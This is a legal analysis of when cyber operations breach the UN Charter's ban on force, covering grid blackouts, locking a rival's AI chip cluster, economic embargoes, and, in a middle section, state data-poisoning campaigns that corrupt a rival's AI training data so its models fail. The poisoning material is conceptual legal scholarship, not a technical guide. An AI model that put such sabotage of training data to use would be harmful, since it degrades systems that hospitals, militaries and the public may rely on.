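Suppose that no troops come. One state's military cyber command uses malware to black out a rival's capital, and no equipment breaks. The length of the blackout changes the result on four of the Tallinn Manual's eight factors:

| Factor | A few minutes | Three days | A month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Irritation | Spoiled food, failing water pumps, hospitals on generators, possibly deaths | Deaths almost certain, and government and business badly impaired |
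| Immediacy | The harm comes at once and ends at once | The harm builds over hours | The worst harm comes after weeks in which the two states could have negotiated |
| Directness | The lights go out with no further step | Deaths depend partly on whether backup power holds | Deaths also depend on fuel, relief and the speed of repairs |
| Measurability | Almost nothing to count | Countable losses, with arguments over individual deaths | Losses too large to dispute, even if the exact total is uncertain |

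The other four factors favour a finding of force however long the blackout lasts. A state's military penetrated deep into a guarded system. International law does not generally tolerate switching off another state's electricity the way it tolerates spying, so presumptive legality does not count in the attacker's favour.

Even so, a blackout of a few minutes causes only inconvenience, so it is not force. On an ordinary night, a hack in Caracas that did only what the officials claimed would have given Venezuela a weak case under Article 2(4).

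A three-day blackout is the hard case. CCDCOE's *Scenario 03* analyses a similar one, in which hackers from a foreign intelligence service hide remote-control equipment in a power company's computers and cut off tens of thousands of homes, many of them for days. Nobody is hurt and nothing breaks. CCDCOE thinks it "doubtful" that this is a use of force, and even less likely that it is an armed attack.

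A death would change that answer. Venezuela's great blackout of 2019 gives some idea of the risk. Reports attributed 26 deaths to it, including six children's, as hospitals struggled to keep equipment running. Maduro accused the United States of a cyberattack, but RUSI notes that most experts blamed a fire on poorly maintained transmission lines. If Maduro had been right, the deaths would have been strong evidence that the cyberattack was a use of force.

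The attacker would argue that the failure of the hospitals' generators, not the malware, killed the patients. But under Australia's 2020 position, indirect consequences count if the attacker intended or should reasonably have expected them. The United States applies a narrower test, whether an operation "proximately" results in death, but patients who die when a hospital loses power are surely among the most predictable victims of an attack on a grid.

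If a blackout lasted a month, deaths would be so likely that most governments could call it a use of force without taking a position on loss of function. The immediacy factor weighs slightly against calling it force, but can't outweigh that much physical harm. The length of a blackout matters mainly because people get hurt when electricity stays off, whereas a computing cluster can stay off for a year without hurting anyone.

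### What governments have said

According to The National, more than 100 states have published views on how international law applies in cyberspace. Two joint texts account for much of that total. The African Union adopted a common position in January 2024 on behalf of its 55 members, and the European Union issued a declaration later that year (Gronke and Steinbrecher 2026, *International law*).

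Most of the national texts in CCDCOE's collection, which date from 2012 to 2023, compare a cyber operation with a conventional use of force, but they differ over what to compare.

Some governments look for physical damage or injury. The United States says states should consider death, injury and the destruction of property, and that a cyber operation is force if it does the kind of damage a bomb or missile would do. Israel gives the example of a hacker reprogramming a railway's controls so that trains collide. Estonia mentions operations against critical infrastructure that cause serious damage, injury or death. None of their statements completely rules out other cases, and Israel expressly says there may be room to examine operations without physical damage as practice develops.

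Ireland's 2023 position is that an operation may be force without physical damage, for instance where there is "significant impairment of functionality of critical infrastructure". Italy calls the classification of such operations controversial but says that classifying them as force could be justified, because states can now interrupt essential services without causing physical damage. Australia's list of relevant harms includes damage to the victim state's "functioning", which is broad enough to cover a blackout but does not clearly do so.

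In Poland's 2022 text, what counts as force depends on the target. Its example for a power plant is permanent and significant damage, while deactivation is enough for a missile defence system. The Polish government does not explain the difference, but a plausible reason is that a country is exposed to attack while its missile defences are off, even if they will work again tomorrow.

France, the Netherlands and Norway take the broadest views of what may count as force. France does not rule out that an operation without physical effects may be a use of force. It would consider the operation's origin, the depth of the intrusion, its actual or intended effects and the nature of the target. One of its examples is penetrating military systems "in order to compromise French defence capabilities". The Netherlands says it cannot rule out that an operation with a "very serious financial or economic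 impact" may be force. Norway looks at scale and effects, "physical or otherwise", and says digital sabotage of a power grid, telecommunications network or banking system may be force if the disruption is severe enough.

All three governments use cautious wording. "May" and "cannot be ruled out" leave open the possibility that loss of function is force, but do not commit these states to that view. Canada, Sweden and Romania endorse the general comparison without saying whether loss of function counts.

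### The sentence the UN removed

A UN working group had a chance to settle at least the general comparison between cyber operations and conventional force. The group, which was open to every member state, negotiated over security in information and communications technologies (ICT) between 2021 and July 2025. An early draft of its final report included a lightly reworded version of Rule 69 of the Tallinn Manual, under which ICT operations could be uses of force if their scale and effects matched those of conventional uses of force.

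Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* lists the EU, Finland, Italy, the Netherlands, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Australia among the supporters of the sentence. It was removed after Russia, Cuba, Iran and others asked for it to be deleted. Gronke and Steinbrecher report that Brazil was also among the states that wanted language on the threshold, and that Israel was among those that resisted it because governments held different views.

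The objectors also worried about self-defence. Russia and Cuba, along with Syria, had urged extreme caution about applying that right to cyber operations. They argued that states did not agree on whether malicious code could be an armed attack at all, and that saying it could might turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations. Defining cyber force would have been a step towards defining a cyber armed attack.

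The UN General Assembly's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) retains a quotation of Article 2(4) but does not indicate when a cyber operation would breach it. The report adds that conduct below the threshold of force may still violate sovereignty or the ban on intervention, and it hands a new permanent body the question of how international law applies.

The working group acted by consensus, so a few determined governments could block a sentence that most of the others accepted. Its omission therefore does not show that the UN's members rejected the comparison with conventional force. The sentence would have settled little about blackouts anyway, since France and the United States can both endorse "scale and effects" while disagreeing about whether an effect must be physical. Still, governments that could not agree to write down the general test are unlikely to agree soon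 on how it applies to blackouts, the hardest case.

The EU's role in the talks shows the same limits. It supported the general comparison at the UN, but Estonia's example of force involves serious damage, injury or death, while Ireland and France do not require physical damage. A test that all EU members can accept must leave open whether loss of function counts as force.

### A cluster that nobody can use

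State B, from the earlier example, trains its most advanced AI on a single cluster of 100,000 chips. Suppose A's malware rewrites the low-level software that starts the chips and locks it with a key that only A holds. The power and cooling still work and no part is broken, but the cluster cannot run any calculations. B's engineers need a year to get around the lock, and by then A has a decisive AI advantage.

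B can make a serious case that this is force. It has lost the use of its machines for a year, as it might have after a missile strike, and Rule 69 compares effects. Conventional force doesn't always break things either. As Brazil notes in its position, the UN's 1974 definition of aggression includes a blockade of ports by armed forces, which can leave every ship and crane intact. A graphite bomb is an even closer comparison, because it is designed to shut down a grid. Few lawyers would hesitate to call it force if A flew over B's cluster and dropped a device that locked the chips, and B would argue that sending the same instructions through a cable shouldn't change the result.

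The French and Polish texts give B a stronger argument. If the cluster trains systems that B's armed forces depend on, B can argue that A has compromised its defence capabilities, and that the cluster is more like a deactivated missile shield than an office network. B would also be exposed for a year, which is a long time for a country.

A would answer that the blockade and the bomb are force because of how they work. Warships enforce a blockade by threatening to fire on anyone who tries to pass, and an aircraft that drops a munition on foreign soil has used a weapon there. Without the involvement of armed forces, B can point only to the loss of something valuable. That loss cannot be enough to make an act a use of force, since an export ban can also leave factories idle for a year, and the prevailing view is that economic pressure is not force.

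A could also argue that a physical test is safer. The National defends a strict reading of Article 2(4) as the best protection against powerful states, which would otherwise have more excuses to retaliate. Finland similarly says that the Charter's purpose is to prevent the escalation of armed activities. A government that combined a broad definition of force with the American view that any unlawful force permits self-defence could claim a right to fire missiles in response to the locking of a data centre, provided that they were necessary and proportionate.

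B's biggest problem is that hardly anybody depends on the cluster from day to day. The governments most willing to count loss of function as a use of force are mostly concerned with public services. Ireland refers to critical infrastructure, and Norway to severe disruption of the state's functioning or widespread economic effects. A grid failure can cut power to a hospital ward, but if a cluster used only for training fails, B's existing AI systems keep running on other machines, and people outside the laboratory may not notice for months. The lockout could decide the balance of power between A and B and still do less immediate harm than a three-day blackout in a provincial city.

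B could designate the cluster as critical infrastructure. The UN General Assembly's report says that each state may decide which of its infrastructure is critical, and mentions data centres among increasingly vulnerable systems. But A need not accept that B's label makes a research machine a public service. The designation would help more if the cluster also ran the models that B's hospitals, banks or air-defence crews used every day, because locking it would then interrupt something people needed immediately.

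Under current law, A has the better argument, because nothing broke, nobody was hurt, and no government has yet called a comparable operation a use of force. But B could cite respectable texts, above all France's, and its claim could become much stronger if a few allies applied them. B would also have a better case if the chips had to be replaced, since a chip that will never run again is broken for every practical purpose, even if its circuits are intact.

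Even if B showed that it had suffered a use of force, that alone would not entitle it to fight back. France says that force with limited or reversible effects may fall short of an armed attack. Some of the Tallinn experts thought that severe but non-destructive effects on critical infrastructure could qualify as one, but B would then face the dispute over the label "critical infrastructure" again.

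CCDCOE suggests that it may be unnecessary to decide whether an operation that causes a blackout was a use of force, provided that the victim can prove some other breach. B may struggle to prove one. Prohibited intervention requires coercion, and A was trying to slow B down without demanding that B change any policy. B's remaining option is to allege a violation of sovereignty. According to Gronke and Steinbrecher, states including the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil told the working group that sovereignty is a binding rule in its own right, and the African Group took a similar position. If these states are right, and the rule covers a lockout that damages nothing, B can respond with countermeasures, such as locking A out of some of A's own machines. Otherwise, force may be the only breach that B can allege.

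## Spoiling a rival's AI training: the proposal to corrupt China's data

A state could do as much harm to a rival's AI programme by spoiling its training data as by locking its computers, which the owner would notice. AI models acquire their abilities from very large collections of examples. If someone falsifies enough of those examples, which engineers call data poisoning, the finished model may work badly, and its developers may not know why.

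Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen asked in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* whether the United States could lawfully corrupt China's AI training data. China had announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Corn and Jensen thought its mass collection of data gave it at least one clear advantage. They concluded that a carefully designed operation could slow China down without breaking international law, but said they were "not advocating for such actions".

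In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, advocates covert data-poisoning operations against the military AI of adversaries such as China and Russia, including in peacetime. But his legal argument is mainly about the American statute that authorises covert action, which can't settle what the United States owes China under international law. Corn and Jensen address that question directly.

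### The argument step by step

Corn and Jensen consider whether China has done anything that would excuse the sabotage. They think it extremely unlikely that developing AI amounts to a use of force or an imminent armed attack, so the United States can't claim self-defence. In most cases developing AI isn't prohibited intervention either, so the United States can't justify the sabotage as a countermeasure. This reasoning is sound, and it is a problem for anyone who wants to deter AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, because the sabotage would have to be lawful without either justification.

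They then argue that corrupting data is unlikely to count as a use of force. They think whether it is prohibited intervention depends on what the United States intends to achieve. They find no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself, just as no rule does so for espionage. If an operation is neither force nor intervention, they see nothing else that would forbid it.

Corn and Jensen leave their reasons on force to a longer book chapter, but the Tallinn Manual's factors support the same conclusion. Corrupting data causes no immediate physical damage or injury. The harm appears months later, and only if the developers use the data and miss the problem. The operation may not be invasive either. INSS (2026), an Israeli security think tank, notes that cyber operations usually require access to protected systems, whereas data poisoning can exploit routine practices such as collecting public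 data.

One of Corn and Jensen's own examples shows where this reasoning could fail. To show that states practise sabotage in peacetime, they write that in the early 1980s the United States supplied the Soviet Union with rigged software that led to a major pipeline disaster. If this happened as they describe, the software destroyed property, which is enough for force under the minimum that the Tallinn experts accepted. It wouldn't matter that the Soviets installed the software themselves. Corn and Jensen accept that cyber sabotage can sometimes be force. Whether corrupted data is force may therefore depend on what the finished system does, possibly years later.

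### When the spoiled model fails later

Suppose one state corrupts medical data in another, and developers there use it to train a model that recommends drug doses. Two years later a hospital relies on the model and several patients die. Or suppose the corrupted data goes into an air-defence system, which misidentifies an airliner as a bomber. The deaths are severe enough for the corruption to count as a use of force, but the two-year delay and the number of people involved in between both weigh against classifying it as one.

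Slow harm weighs against a finding of force because it leaves time to respond, but a victim that doesn't know about the sabotage can't use that time. According to INSS, users may never see the original manipulation and may encounter only its effects. There is little reason to count a delay in the saboteur's favor if it only helped to hide the operation.

Directness is a bigger obstacle to calling the corruption a use of force. Before corrupted data can kill a patient, engineers must choose the data, test the model and release it, a hospital must adopt it, and a doctor must follow its advice. The attacker would compare this to the export ban on insulin, which causes deaths too indirectly to count as force.

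The comparison isn't very good, because a government facing an export ban knows about it and can look elsewhere, while the doctor who follows a corrupted model doesn't know there is anything to avoid. Poisoning a reservoir is a closer comparison. People still have to turn on the tap and drink, but nobody would say that this makes the poisoning indirect. A step that the victim takes in ignorance, as the attacker expected, shouldn't break the link between the act and the harm.

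Much then depends on what the attacker expected. Australia's foreseeability test would cover sabotage intended to make a model fail in a hospital. It might not cover sabotage intended only to slow a rival's research, if a hospital later bought the underperforming model and failed to test it. The narrower American test is harder to meet in either case.

This creates a problem for the "precision tools" that Corn and Jensen have in mind. Precision makes sabotage less likely to hurt bystanders, but the more exactly a state controls when and how a system fails, the more directly it causes the consequences. Conti accepts that a misfire or misidentification could lead to physical destruction, and wants planners to keep operations away from systems that support civilian infrastructure. If a weapon fails as the saboteur planned and kills its crew, the saboteur has a weak argument that the deaths were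 indirect.

The harm may also be difficult to confine to military systems. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* notes that armed forces are tempted to mix their own intelligence with commercial and public data, and reports that American forces nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship after an AI system led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The article doesn't attribute that incident to sabotage, but a corrupted system could produce the same kind of error, and a deceived state might then use force against a third country. In that case, the sabotage would cause the harm only indirectly, through a commander's order.

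Proof would be difficult even in the hospital case. Models also make mistakes without sabotage, so the victim would need to show that the corrupted data caused the deaths. Until someone dies or something breaks, the sabotage probably isn't a use of force. By the time it becomes one, the victim can usually protect itself by switching the model off, so it would have little need to use force in self-defence.

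### Coercing a state that doesn't know

An operation that is not a use of force may still be a prohibited intervention if it coerces a state on a matter the state is entitled to decide for itself. Lawyers call such matters the state's reserved domain.

AI policy easily falls within the reserved domain. Marko Milanovic (2023), in *Revisiting Coercion as an Element of Prohibited Intervention in International Law*, gives the example of American pressure on other governments to keep equipment from the Chinese company Huawei out of their mobile networks. Those governments were entitled to choose their own suppliers, just as a state is entitled to decide whether to build advanced AI. The answer is less clear if the data belongs to a private company. Milanovic says that measures against companies fall outside the rule against intervention unless a state uses them to coerce another state indirectly.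 Spoiling a company's product to help a competitor wouldn't break the rule, but spoiling it because a national AI plan depends on it might.

Coercion is much harder to establish. People usually think of it as a demand backed by a threat, which Milanovic calls the extortion model. In 2017, for example, Saudi Arabia and its allies cut off much of Qatar's trade and travel and presented thirteen demands, including the closure of the television network Al Jazeera. Whether or not the pressure was severe enough to be unlawful, Qatar knew what they wanted and what would happen if it refused. A government that doesn't know its data is corrupt has no demand to accept or refuse, so secret sabotage cannot coerce it under this model.

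Milanovic argues that there is a second kind of coercion, in which one state takes away another's control over its own affairs. The best example is a hacker who secretly changes the vote count in a foreign election. The hacker demands nothing, and the operation works best if nobody finds out. Yet every state that has published a view on the question seems to accept that some election hacking is prohibited intervention. It would be absurd if the most successful hacks were lawful because they stayed secret. Most of the Tallinn experts also thought that the victim need not know about the operation.

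The control model also fits older law. The International Court of Justice treated support for rebels as intervention without requiring any demand. Lawyers say the same of recognising a breakaway region's independence too early. Milanovic is persuasive, and the victim's ignorance shouldn't decide whether an act counts as intervention.

But corrupting a rival's AI training data differs from hacking its election. An election hacker replaces the voters' decision with another one. A state whose training data is corrupt can still adopt any AI policy it likes, but it gets worse results. If the rule protects a government's freedom to decide, it may not cover sabotage that only makes the government's policy less likely to succeed.

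Some governments take a wider view of what the rule protects. Milanovic quotes New Zealand as saying that a prolonged disinformation campaign might be intervention if it significantly undermines a state's public health efforts in a pandemic. Poland includes an operation that stops people from filing tax returns online. In both examples the government can still choose its policy but cannot carry it out properly. But both involve public services, and an AI research project is further from the cases governments had in mind. According to Lawfare's *A Frontier Without Direction?*, Britain's 2022 examples came from energy, essential medical care, economic stability and democratic processes.

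The US Defense Department objects to the control model. Its general counsel, Caroline Krass, warned in 2023 that if losing control were enough, any disruptive cyber activity could count as intervention, even when it affected another state by accident. Milanovic would address this concern by requiring intent and a serious effect, and deliberately ruining a rival's main AI project would satisfy both requirements. But Krass also seemed to want proof that an operation was meant to induce a particular act or omission, and the Netherlands says the goal must be to change the target state's behaviour. Under either approach, sabotage meant only to make a Chinese model worse might not count as intervention.

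In *On Coercion in International Law*, Helal (2019) defines coercion as a bargaining strategy. Under that definition, secretly corrupting a rival's training data seems not to be coercion, because a state can't bargain with a rival that doesn't know it is in a negotiation. Yet Helal concludes that cyber attacks on matters in the reserved domain breach the ban on intervention even if they destroy nothing. That conclusion is easier to explain with Milanovic's control model than with Helal's own definition.

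Corn and Jensen say the test is whether the United States intends to "dictate China's actions or deprive it of some protected prerogative". The second half of that test seems close to the control model, and their hypothetical operation is meant to impede a policy that China has publicly adopted. They reply, in effect, that it depends on details such as where the data came from and how valuable it is at that stage of development. An operation against a minor data set might be too trivial to count as intervention, but it would also do little to change who leads in AI. An operation large enough to produce a decisive AI advantage would be much harder to defend, because the size of the effect counts towards coercion even without physical damage.

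### Sovereignty as a rule or a principle

Corn and Jensen are probably right that no rule bans cyber sabotage by name, but that does little to show that it is lawful. No rule bans flying aircraft either, yet American flights over Nicaragua breached its sovereignty.

The comparison with espionage is also weak, because a spy copies information and tries to leave everything as it was, while sabotage is meant to change something. The American position on remote cyber operations depends partly on that difference. *International Law and Cyberspace* (Visek, 2024) quotes a 2016 speech in which Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, said that such operations were not a "per se violation of international law", particularly if they had no effects or trivial ones. Sabotage that ruined a national AI project would have more than trivial effects.

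The sabotage may therefore be unlawful if sovereignty is a binding rule. This argument appeals to the victim, who doesn't have to prove coercion. Wheatley (2023), in *Election hacking, the rule of sovereignty, and deductive reasoning*, describes the same appeal in debates about election hacking.

Corn has long been on the other side of this dispute. *Respect for Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (Schmitt and Vihul, 2017) reports that the Pentagon accepted in 1999 that some cyber operations might violate sovereignty, and that a 2016 talk by Corn gave public signs that it was reconsidering. Britain went further in 2018 and denied that any sovereignty rule bars cyber activity, as Just Security reported. The United States has never officially adopted the British view, and Milanovic (2023) found Britain isolated.

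The states that treat sovereignty as a rule of international law have little else in common. Norway's 2021 position, in CCDCOE's collection, calls it a primary rule. Besides Brazil and Japan, Temple Law School lists Canada, Ireland and Costa Rica among the states that hold this view. Most NATO members agree, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, which summarises a 2026 survey by the lawyers Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu. China would have its own reasons to invoke sovereignty, since it favours strict national control over digital infrastructure, as *Sovereignty in Cyberspace from the Viewpoint of International Law* (2025) observes.

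Even these states may disagree about whether corrupting data breaks the rule. Kasper and Veersalu found that most NATO members would probably say an operation breaks it if it causes physical damage, injury or other substantial harm, but not if its effects are negligible. These members would judge anything in between case by case. A failed AI project falls in between, because the loss may be enormous but nothing is physically damaged.

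The Tallinn Manual gives two grounds for finding a breach of sovereignty, and Tsvetelina van Benthem's *Two nodes of interaction* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) applies them to AI. The first is infringing a state's territorial integrity, which is hard to show if the saboteur never enters the victim's systems and only leaves false material for its developers to collect. The second is interfering with inherently governmental functions. Training a commercial chatbot isn't one of these, but training a system for the defence ministry comes much closer.

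Van Benthem thinks a state may strengthen its position by treating AI infrastructure as critical or essential. Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024. But if another state corrupted the models in them, Britain could not claim a breach of sovereignty without abandoning its own view of the law.

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) uses "AI sovereignty" to mean the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technology, and it lists data sets among the things an adversary might degrade. Sovereignty in this sense is a measure of capability, so a state can lose most of it without anyone violating its legal rights, for instance if its engineers emigrate.

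A sovereignty rule would matter most to countries that the saboteur never meant to harm. If a Chinese hospital model trained on corrupted data were exported to Kenya and failed there, Kenya could hardly show that the United States had intended to control its affairs. It might still allege a breach of sovereignty, which Milanovic says generally doesn't require intent.

Corn and Jensen also discuss sovereignty in their book chapter and still conclude that carefully crafted tools might cross no legal threshold. For a large operation, that conclusion is safest if sovereignty is not a rule and coercion requires an attempt to change the victim's behaviour. Even Britain, which rejects the sovereignty rule, doesn't hold both views. Its attorney general said in 2022 that Britain should be ready to consider disruptive cyber operations coercive even if they force no specific conduct on the victim. Milanovic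 points out that a state that rejects the sovereignty rule has a reason to define coercion broadly. The United States comes closest to holding both views, but it hasn't formally committed itself on sovereignty.

### State B's ruined training run

Suppose A corrupts the data for B's next model. B's 100,000 chips run normally for months, but the finished model is useless. By the time B has found the cause and trained a replacement, it is a year behind, and A has a decisive AI advantage.

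B has a weaker case for calling this force than it had when A locked the cluster, because the lockout caused a loss of function and here every machine kept working. B lost time, electricity and the model it would otherwise have trained. It could still argue, using France's position, that A compromised B's defence capabilities. But if B discards the corrupted model before anyone relies on it, nobody gets hurt, and the sabotage almost certainly isn't force.

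Intervention is B's best claim. A deliberately prevented B from carrying out a central national policy, with extremely serious consequences. On Milanovic's control model, that may well be coercion. The same reasoning would help B in the lockout case, where A also made no demands. On the Dutch view, B would have to show that A wanted to change B's behaviour, which is difficult because A was content for B to keep trying and failing.

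If B's engineers had found the corrupted data before training began, B could still allege intervention, because Milanovic would count failed attempts as intervention. But B would have no realistic chance of proving a use of force, because the failed attempt would have done so little harm.

A claim based on sovereignty would be stronger if B's government ran the project for military purposes, and weaker if a private company ran it and A never entered its systems. If either claim succeeded, B could take countermeasures to make A stop and pay compensation, but compensation would not restore the year B lost.

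B would also need to discover the sabotage and show that A was responsible. Training runs sometimes fail because of accidental flaws in the data, so B might blame its own engineers.

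## Economic pressure: Brazil's rejected amendment of 1945

A state can also hold a rival back by refusing to trade with it, without touching its machines or data. The prevailing view that such a refusal is not force rests largely on a vote in June 1945, when governments were drafting the UN Charter.

### The vote at San Francisco

At the San Francisco conference that wrote the Charter between April and June 1945, Brazil proposed that the article also ban "the threat or use of economic measures" where this went against the new organisation's purposes. *The Arab Oil Embargo and United States Pressure against Chile* (Brosche, 1974) reports that the delegates rejected the amendment by 26 votes to 2.

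Brazil's amendment would have banned only economic measures that conflicted with the UN's purposes, not every tariff and boycott. But those purposes include friendly relations and economic cooperation, so it would have been hard to say in advance which embargoes were illegal.

The reasons for the vote are harder to establish than the result. An index to the conference papers (United Nations, 1955) shows that the committee rejected the amendment on 4 June, and that Belgium, Brazil, France, New Zealand, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States spoke on the article that day. Brosche quotes the American delegate as saying that the drafters intended an "absolute all-inclusive prohibition" and added the words "or in any other manner" so that there would be "no loopholes". That description does not fit well with an article that leaves out economic coercion, and Brosche thinks it keeps the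 wider reading possible.

The committee's official report supports the same view. It rules out the unilateral use of force by states "or similar coercive measures", as Erin Pobjie notes in *elements of use of force*. However, the committee was responding to a Norwegian amendment, and the report's next sentence is about the use of arms in self-defence, so the phrase is weak support for a ban on embargoes.

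### What a rejected amendment proves

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the rules for interpreting treaties, and courts apply them to older treaties as customary law. An interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and takes account of any later agreement among the parties about what the words mean. Under Article 32, drafting history such as the 1945 vote is only a supplementary aid. It can confirm a reading of "force", but it can determine the word's meaning only if the other methods leave that meaning unclear or lead to an absurd result.

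The word "force" in the Charter is probably ambiguous. Pobjie finds that the closest definition in the Oxford English Dictionary concerns physical strength and violence, but Brosche consulted several dictionaries and thought that they allowed both this reading and a broader one. The Charter's other official languages don't settle the question, because they use equivalent words.

The strongest textual point for the wide reading is that Article 2(4) uses the word "force", while the Charter's preamble and some of its other articles use "armed force". Lawyers normally assume that drafters who chose different words meant different things. But Article 44 applies when the Security Council "has decided to use force", and the rest of the article is about members supplying troops, so the drafters left out "armed" at least once when they plainly meant it. Article 41 doesn't settle the matter either.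 It lists the interruption of economic relations among the measures that do not involve armed force, but Article 2(4) could still cover more than armed force.

If the text is ambiguous, the vote is evidence of its meaning, but delegates may reject an amendment because they oppose it or because they think the text already covers the point. Governments that favored the narrow reading later argued that Brazil would not have needed its amendment if "force" already included economic measures. Their opponents argued that the conference had found the addition unnecessary because the word was already broad. This second explanation is hard to reconcile with a vote of 26 to 2, since delegates who believed that the article already banned economic coercion had little reason to vote against saying so.

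### The developing states' case

Governments reopened the question in the 1960s. In 1963 the UN General Assembly created a special committee, initially of 27 states, to spell out the basic principles of relations between states. It held six sessions between 1964 and 1970. By then many former colonies had joined the UN, and they pointed out that they had had no say at San Francisco.

Ghana, India, Nigeria, Madagascar, Burma, Yugoslavia and the United Arab Republic (Egypt's name at the time) wanted "force" to include economic and political pressure. So did the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. The United States, the United Kingdom, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Australia and Sweden wanted to limit it to armed force. Argentina, Guatemala, Lebanon and Venezuela also took the narrow view in 1964, so the division wasn't simply between rich and poor states. Venezuela had moved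 to the wide view by 1970.

The United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventeenth Meeting* (1964) contains one of the best arguments for the wide view, made by Yugoslavia's delegate, Vilfan, in Mexico City on 9 September 1964. Vilfan started from the premise that Article 2(4) protects the territorial integrity and political independence of states. If those are what matter, it makes little sense to forbid one way of destroying them and permit another. Many new states depended on a single crop or mineral, and a large buyer or lender could dictate policy to such a state without using troops.

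Vilfan also had a better explanation of the 1945 vote. On this account, Brazil was trying to bring the separate subject of intervention under the ban on force, and the conference refused to merge the two. The conference did not define force, and it left the word unqualified when it could easily have added "armed". Vilfan allowed that the delegates may not have thought economic pressure could threaten a state's independence. By 1964 it could, and Vilfan thought that a constitution like the Charter should be read in the light of current circumstances.

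Ghana, India and Yugoslavia proposed treating pressure as force only if it had the effect of threatening a state's territorial integrity or political independence, so most sanctions and trade disputes would have stayed outside Article 2(4).

Another argument against the narrow reading is that it is unfair. Rich and poor countries alike gave up the right to attack their neighbours, but a ban limited to armed force lets them keep using economic power, and rich countries have most of it. A small exporter of copper or cocoa might be able to resist armed coercion, but it can't resist the economic coercion that the narrow reading allows.

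Australia's delegate, Kenneth Bailey, replied that the Charter could not take on a new meaning merely to suit new members. He relied on Article 44 rather than the Brazilian vote, though he doubted that Brazil's amendment could support the wide reading. He also asked who would judge whether an economic measure had the forbidden effect. Vilfan answered that the victim would judge first and UN bodies would decide afterwards. But the victim would have an interest in the result, and three of the states best able to apply economic pressure could veto any decision of the Security Council.

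Other delegates feared that the wide reading would weaken the limits on self-defence. If an embargo counted as force, they argued, its target might claim a right to respond with armed force. Vilfan thought Article 51 clearly ruled this out, since it requires an armed attack. This is a good answer on the majority view of self-defence, but it fails under the American doctrine that any unlawful force permits self-defence. The danger was therefore greatest under the legal view of the United States, which was one of the main opponents of the wide reading.

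### The compromise of 1970

The two camps never agreed on what "force" meant. Brosche reports that in private consultations they moved economic pressure from the principle on force to the separate principle of non-intervention. Britain's delegate, Sinclair, stressed that this did not make all such pressure lawful, and that some of it "might well constitute illegal intervention".

The General Assembly adopted the Friendly Relations Declaration by consensus on 24 October 1970. Its passage on force doesn't mention economic measures, but its passage on intervention forbids states to use "economic, political or any other type of measures" to coerce another state into subordinating "the exercise of its sovereign rights" and to secure advantages from it. A similar Assembly declaration of 1965 had "or" before the part about advantages. The 1970 text has "and", so, read literally, it applies only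 when a state seeks both subordination and advantages. The change may matter little in practice, because a government that gives way under pressure nearly always hands over some advantage.

Supporters of the wide reading of "force" knew that it had not been adopted. The preamble recalls a duty to refrain from economic coercion aimed at a state's independence. Romania regarded the kinds of coercion listed there as examples of unlawful force, but Czechoslovakia complained that the drafters had left the point out of the operative text. Nigeria, speaking for the African states, regretted that the committee had not accepted that "force" includes economic and political pressure.

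Pobjie concludes that the Declaration settled nothing about the meaning of "force". An agreement among all UN members would have outranked the drafting history, but governments reached none in 1970. Interpreters therefore have to rely on the 1945 vote, which is only a supplementary means of interpretation, to support the narrow reading.

### Copper and oil

Two disputes soon tested the compromise. The first began after Chile elected Salvador Allende president in 1970 and nationalised its copper mines, deducting so much for "excess profits" that the two main American owners received no compensation. According to figures quoted by Brosche, credit from American banks fell from $220 million to $25 million within fourteen months. The United States also held 40 per cent of the votes on the board of the Inter-American Development Bank, enough to block some kinds of loan. In December 1972 Allende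 told the General Assembly that Chile faced an "invisible financial and economic blockade", which he called an indirect form of aggression and an intervention in Chile's affairs.

Chile's army overthrew Allende in September 1973. Brosche considers American economic policy a major cause, though not the only one. If so, the case strongly supports the developing states' position, because economic pressure helped to bring down a government, and border skirmishes very rarely do that. But it also shows why a ban would be hard to apply. The World Bank stopped lending to Chile too, and its president, Robert McNamara, said this was because Chile was managing its economy badly. A bank may refuse to lend to a bad credit risk, and an outsider can't easily tell such a refusal from a political one.

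In the second dispute, developing states applied the pressure. On 17 October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, ten Arab oil producers agreed to cut output by at least 5 per cent a month until Israel left the territories it had occupied in 1967. Some of them stopped all shipments to the United States and then to the Netherlands. In November the producers exempted the other members of the European Community from further cuts, in appreciation of their "political stand".

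Three of the ten, Algeria, Egypt and Syria, had earlier sponsored a proposal to class economic pressure against a state's independence or territory as a prohibited use of force. They could argue that the embargo was consistent with that proposal. It directly affected about 6 per cent of American oil consumption, which hardly threatened the independence of the United States, and they wanted to recover Arab land, not take another state's. But they were plainly trying to change American and Dutch foreign policy, which is one of the matters that the rule against intervention protects.

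The American response suggests that Washington's lawyers had little legal basis for challenging the Arab oil embargo. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger spoke of "economic pressure" and warned of retaliation. Richard Gardner, a law professor who had served in the State Department, wanted the president to be able to withhold American exports and aid in return. He also called for new rules of international law on access to raw materials, probably because he doubted that the existing rules were enough. The United States had insisted for years that "force" meant armed force, so it was badly placed to argue that an oil embargo broke Article 2(4). The Arab producers lifted the embargo against the United States in March 1974.

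### Why a blockade counts and an embargo does not

In December 1974, nine months later, the General Assembly adopted its Definition of Aggression. Article 1 refers to "armed force", and the Definition's list of examples includes a blockade of another state's ports or coasts by armed forces. Governments did not add embargoes to the list, even though one had just shaken the world economy.

A blockade and an embargo can cause the same shortages. But a blockading state uses warships to stop its victim's trade with every other country, while an embargoing state withholds its own goods and leaves the victim free to buy elsewhere. No state has a general duty to sell to another, so an embargo denies the victim goods it had no right to.

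Distinguishing economic pressure from force is sensible when the target can buy from other sellers. If one country is the only source of something essential, its embargo can cut off supply as completely as a blockade would, but it still isn't force, because no armed forces are involved.

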